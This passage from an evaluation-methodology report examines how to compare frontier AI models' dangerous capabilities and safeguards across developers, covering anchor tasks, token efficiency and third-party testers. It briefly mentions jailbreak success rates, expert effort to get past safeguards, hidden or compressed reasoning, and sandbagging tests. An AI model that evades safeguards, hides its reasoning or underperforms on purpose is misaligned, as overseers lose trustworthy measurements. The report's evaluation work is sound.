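The method also relies on access to the model's reasoning. Without it, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Companies often withhold the reasoning from outsiders, which is why all 16 target models are open-weight. In a separate coding test with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The researchers did not repeat this test in cybersecurity, where hiding the reasoning had raised the error more.

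Outside testers sometimes don't even get a summary of a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Astra also reasons in a more compressed style than Sol. It can solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with four minutes for Sol. A judge calibrated on older models might misread Astra, just as the 2024 judges misread the first reasoning models.

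Pairwise judging is most useful to a developer comparing its own models, because the developer has all their transcripts. It could also work for models from different companies, but only if the companies gave their transcripts to the same judge.

The method also doesn't remove the need for harder tests, because someone has to measure the reference models on unsaturated tasks. In science, the error for the early 2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous six months but 10.39 with references from 2023. The method costs $55 to $105 for each six-month period, which makes it a cheap way to keep a test useful for another generation or so while someone writes a replacement.

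### Comparing effort when success is equal

Two models that solve the same tasks may need very different amounts of work. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) as Sol, or about a sixth as many per solved challenge. If the next model also scores 99%, its token count could still show whether it is better than Astra.

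Safeguards can also be compared by how much effort it takes to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they tested, so counting successful attacks would not separate the systems. But two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards for certain requests.

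Tokens are a reasonable measure of effort within one company, but they are less useful between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently. Time depends on the hardware, and cost depends on what the company charges. On a set of coding tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used a third of Sol's tokens but cost about 15% more per task, which implies that each token cost about 3.5 times as much. Irregular estimated that Astra's successes in its cybersecurity tests cost a third as much as Sol's, assuming equal prices per token. If Astra's tokens cost 3.5 times as much in those tests too, the saving would disappear.

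Failures can also distort the comparison. A model that cannot solve a task may keep working until its budget runs out, so a high token count may partly reflect a low success rate. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it avoided this problem by comparing costs only on tasks that both DeepSeek and an American model, GPT-5.4 mini, had solved. DeepSeek was 53% cheaper on one test and 41% more expensive on another, so which model cost less depended on the test.

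Efficiency also differs from reach, meaning the hardest tasks a model can do. Suppose a new model uses a quarter as many tokens as the old one at the same price per token, so an attacker can afford four attempts instead of one. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, four attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 76%. But if the task is beyond the model, four attempts achieve no more than one. Astra needs much less work than Sol, yet neither solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Cheaper known attacks are a danger in themselves, but they don't show that a model is approaching the next threshold.

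A developer can show both a model's efficiency and its reach by reporting how its success rate changes with the budget. OpenAI does this for ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in turning known flaws into working attacks. How quickly the curve rises shows the model's efficiency, and where it flattens gives some idea of its reach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra improved on Sol in both, succeeding on 42.4% of challenges compared with Sol's 30.3% while using substantially fewer tokens.

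### Linking different tests through shared tasks

Token counts don't help when two developers use entirely different tests. The developers could instead include some of the same tasks, called anchor tasks, in both tests so that all the results can be put on one scale.

Suppose one company runs test A on model P, and another runs test B on model Q. Each test has its own tasks plus 20 anchor tasks that appear in both.

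| | Anchors solved | Other tasks solved | Ability, relative to the anchors' difficulty | Difficulty of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, test A | 10 of 20 | 75% | 0 | −1.1 |
| Model Q, test B | 15 of 20 | 50% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

P seems better on the tests' own tasks, with 75% against Q's 50%, but Q does better on the anchors. P solves half of the anchors, so its ability equals their difficulty, which we can set to zero. Q solves three quarters of them, which gives odds of three to one, or an ability of 1.1 logits.

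We can work out the difficulty of the other tasks from these abilities. P solves 75% of test A's tasks, so their difficulty must be 1.1 logits below P's ability. Q solves half of test B's tasks, so their difficulty equals Q's ability. Since Q's ability is 1.1 logits above P's, test B is 2.2 logits harder than test A. We can now estimate that Q would solve about 90% of test A's tasks and P only 25% of test B's. We can place any other model that takes either test on the same scale.

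Twenty anchors keep the arithmetic simple but are too few in practice. The 95% margin of error on Q's lead is about 1.3 logits, larger than the lead. With 200 anchors it would be about 0.4.

Now suppose the anchors are four logits easier, so that both models are near the ceiling. P would solve 98.2% of them on average and Q 99.4%. There is about a 60% chance that both would solve all 20, which would hide Q's lead. Anyone who read the tie as equal ability would conclude that test B was only 1.1 logits harder than test A. The standard error of the gap would be about 3.3 logits, nearly five times as large as before. Anchors that neither model can solve would be just as uninformative.

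Developers therefore have to choose anchors that their best models still often fail, and link an old test to its replacement before the old one saturates. In biology, questions from the Virology Capabilities Test would currently suit this purpose, because the best models score between 55% and 60%. Developers would have to keep the anchors unchanged and out of training data, which gets harder as more organisations use them. They would also have to agree on which tools models can use, how many attempts they get and how to treat refusals, because anchors correct only for the difficulty of the other tasks.

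OpenAI's revised MLE-Bench already contains tasks that could serve as anchors. Its 72 machine learning problems include the most informative ones from the 2024 version, with new problems replacing saturated ones. But OpenAI also changed the scoring, and now ranks each solution against a set of strong reference solutions. It would have to rescore earlier models' work the same way to use the retained problems as anchors.

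### Linking tests through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index links existing tests through models that have scores on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. The data included 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs, but every model had scores on at least four tests.

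The result restores two of the lost comparisons for general ability. The ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a lead of 0.2 units equals four or five months of progress.

However, the method is less reliable at the ends of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had done well on them yet. They also assume that one number can describe a model's ability, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. Hacking and biology therefore each need their own scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic have too few biology tests in common to build the biology one.

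*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern about the standard statistical tools, which were developed for tests that many people take. AI tests usually have far more tasks and far fewer test takers, whose abilities may fall into clusters. A scale based on only a few frontier models could look more precise than it is.

Anchors also work only if testers know which tasks each model solved. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each task, which would also help reveal faulty questions. For dangerous capability evaluations, a company could number its tasks and publish whether the model passed each one, without revealing what the tasks were.

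### Having one tester run the same test on every model

An outside body that tests every company's models itself can avoid most differences in method. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes assessments in which outsiders deliberately use different methods from the developer's. Such assessments are a good check on one company's conclusions, but they produce comparable scores only if the assessor uses the same methods on other companies' models.

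SecureBio, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the security company Gray Swan each run their own tests on models from several developers. Gray Swan publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Tester | What it tests | What it publishes | Ability or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Scores for named models | Mainly ability, also refusals |
| UK AI Security Institute | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, autonomy and safeguards | Mostly trends, with some results for named models | Both |
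| CAISI | Cybersecurity and general abilities | Scores for named models, until it stopped publishing in 2026 | Mainly ability |
| Gray Swan | Misuse and agents' behaviour | Scores for 78 named models | Mainly safeguards and behaviour |

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a ranking can change when models are tested the same way. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and gave the models the same agent software and equivalent token budgets. It placed V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

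Some of the scores in that evaluation also show how a ceiling can affect a ranking. On three mathematics contests where Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek both scored above 90%, DeepSeek was ahead by one to five points. On tests with more headroom, Opus led 46% to 32% in cybersecurity, 60% to 44% in translating software between programming languages, and 63% to 46% in abstract reasoning. CAISI combined all the tests using item response theory and found that Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. However, cybersecurity was the only dangerous capability among the five domains and counted for only a fifth of the total.

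Using the same method for every model does not make room for higher scores either. Astra has already reached the maximum on ExploitBench, but the benchmark can still rank open-weight models. When CAISI tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, it counted the ExploitBench tasks in which each model reached each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, clearly beating the previous best open-weight model. This ranking is useful because nobody can enforce filters on a model that people run themselves.

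CAISI's public comparisons have since stopped. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

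American organisations have recently begun work on common tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, launched a platform in July that will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. Working with CAISSI, the company Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem and ran it on about 30 frontier models. The best models scored about 67% on its 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, which leaves room for scores to rise. Because DualChem tests chemistry directly, it could help fill a gap left by OpenAI, which infers chemical capability from biology. The researchers also found that, in most cases, models answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

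The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems since 2023, running most tasks ten times per model. It could probably rank developers better than anyone outside the companies, but its trends report is explicitly not meant to compare specific models or developers. Most of the report's charts show only the best result so far, so the public learns how fast abilities are growing but not whose model is ahead. The institute's biology tests also still left room for higher scores at the end of 2025. Models had beaten experts on its open-ended questions by up to 60%, but the experts had scored only 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. Models also still struggled to design plasmids, small rings of DNA, from start to finish.

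SecureBio comes closest to a public comparison of dangerous biological ability across developers, because it gives models the same questions and handles refusals the same way. But its access to the models varies. For Astra, OpenAI switched off its production classifiers and provided a helpful-only version as well as the ordinary one. If another company offers only its public model, refusals may leave too few answers to compare. A fair comparison requires similar access from every developer, which a regulator could make a condition of release.

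Gray Swan has the widest public coverage, with 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse. These tests measure the chance that a single jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, succeeds. In biology, the figure is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan does not measure how much the answers a jailbreak produces would help an attacker. Gemini's safeguards fail about twice as often, but if its answers were useful less than about half as often as Astra's, Gemini would still give less dangerous help overall. Comparing how much dangerous help models give therefore also requires a test of ability. The jailbreak scores are also approaching zero, the best possible result, so this test could saturate as well.

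Funding matters for a body that ranks companies. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. It has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it grades. The results don't suggest favouritism, since an Nvidia model came last in Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

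### What developers could report differently

Some improvements require no new tests. Alongside each rating, a developer could report how far the model is from the thresholds on either side, with a margin of error. For a perfect score, it would report only a lower limit. OpenAI already gives 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests and uses the Wilson method for its tests of deliberate underperformance. It could give intervals for every capability score too. Reporting the distances to the thresholds would help show how long current safeguards will be enough, provided that the tests are good proxies for the danger. Readers could not use these distances to rank companies, because each company sets its own thresholds.

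Developers could also label every rating with its basis, using fixed terms such as "demonstrated" or "precautionary". OpenAI has used "meets" for both, so readers have had to guess whether it has found new evidence. With clear labels, governments and competitors would know when a company has actually seen a dangerous ability.

A company could make it easier to recognise when a model has crossed a capability threshold by announcing in advance which test results would change the model's rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A model can pass a proxy test without being able to do the real work, so a company whose model reaches a quantitative threshold could leave the rating unchanged if it explains why.

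Publishing the threshold in advance could tempt a company to test less thoroughly once a model came close to it. The company could instead give the threshold to an outside tester before the evaluation begins, and the tester could publish it with the results. This would prevent the company from choosing a threshold to fit the score, much as choosing tests early prevented CAISI from picking those that supported a conclusion.

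Finally, developers could run old and new tests together before retiring the old ones. OpenAI did this in biology, where the card that introduced three new tests also reported results for two old ones a final time. Readers can therefore compare Sol and Astra on both old tests and at least two of the new ones. Astra did slightly worse than Sol on the old tests, scoring 0.0% against 7.6% at picking out proteins that bind their targets and 11.27% against 13.7% at designing DNA. It did better or about the same on the new ones.

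This was good practice, but these tests are a weak basis for comparison. Astra scored 0.0% on the protein test, which leaves its ability there unmeasured, and OpenAI doubted that the DNA test measured real biological skill. The old and new tests need to overlap while scores on the old one are still informative.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI retired its two saturated tests without such an overlap. Giving them to Astra would have added little, because Sol had nearly reached the maximum on the capture-the-flag set. Running the replacement tests on older models would be more useful. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of the earlier capture-the-flag challenges, so that test measured its ability well. If OpenAI ran the model on ExploitGym and it solved a reasonable share of the challenges, the company could connect its 2025 results to those for Sol and Astra.
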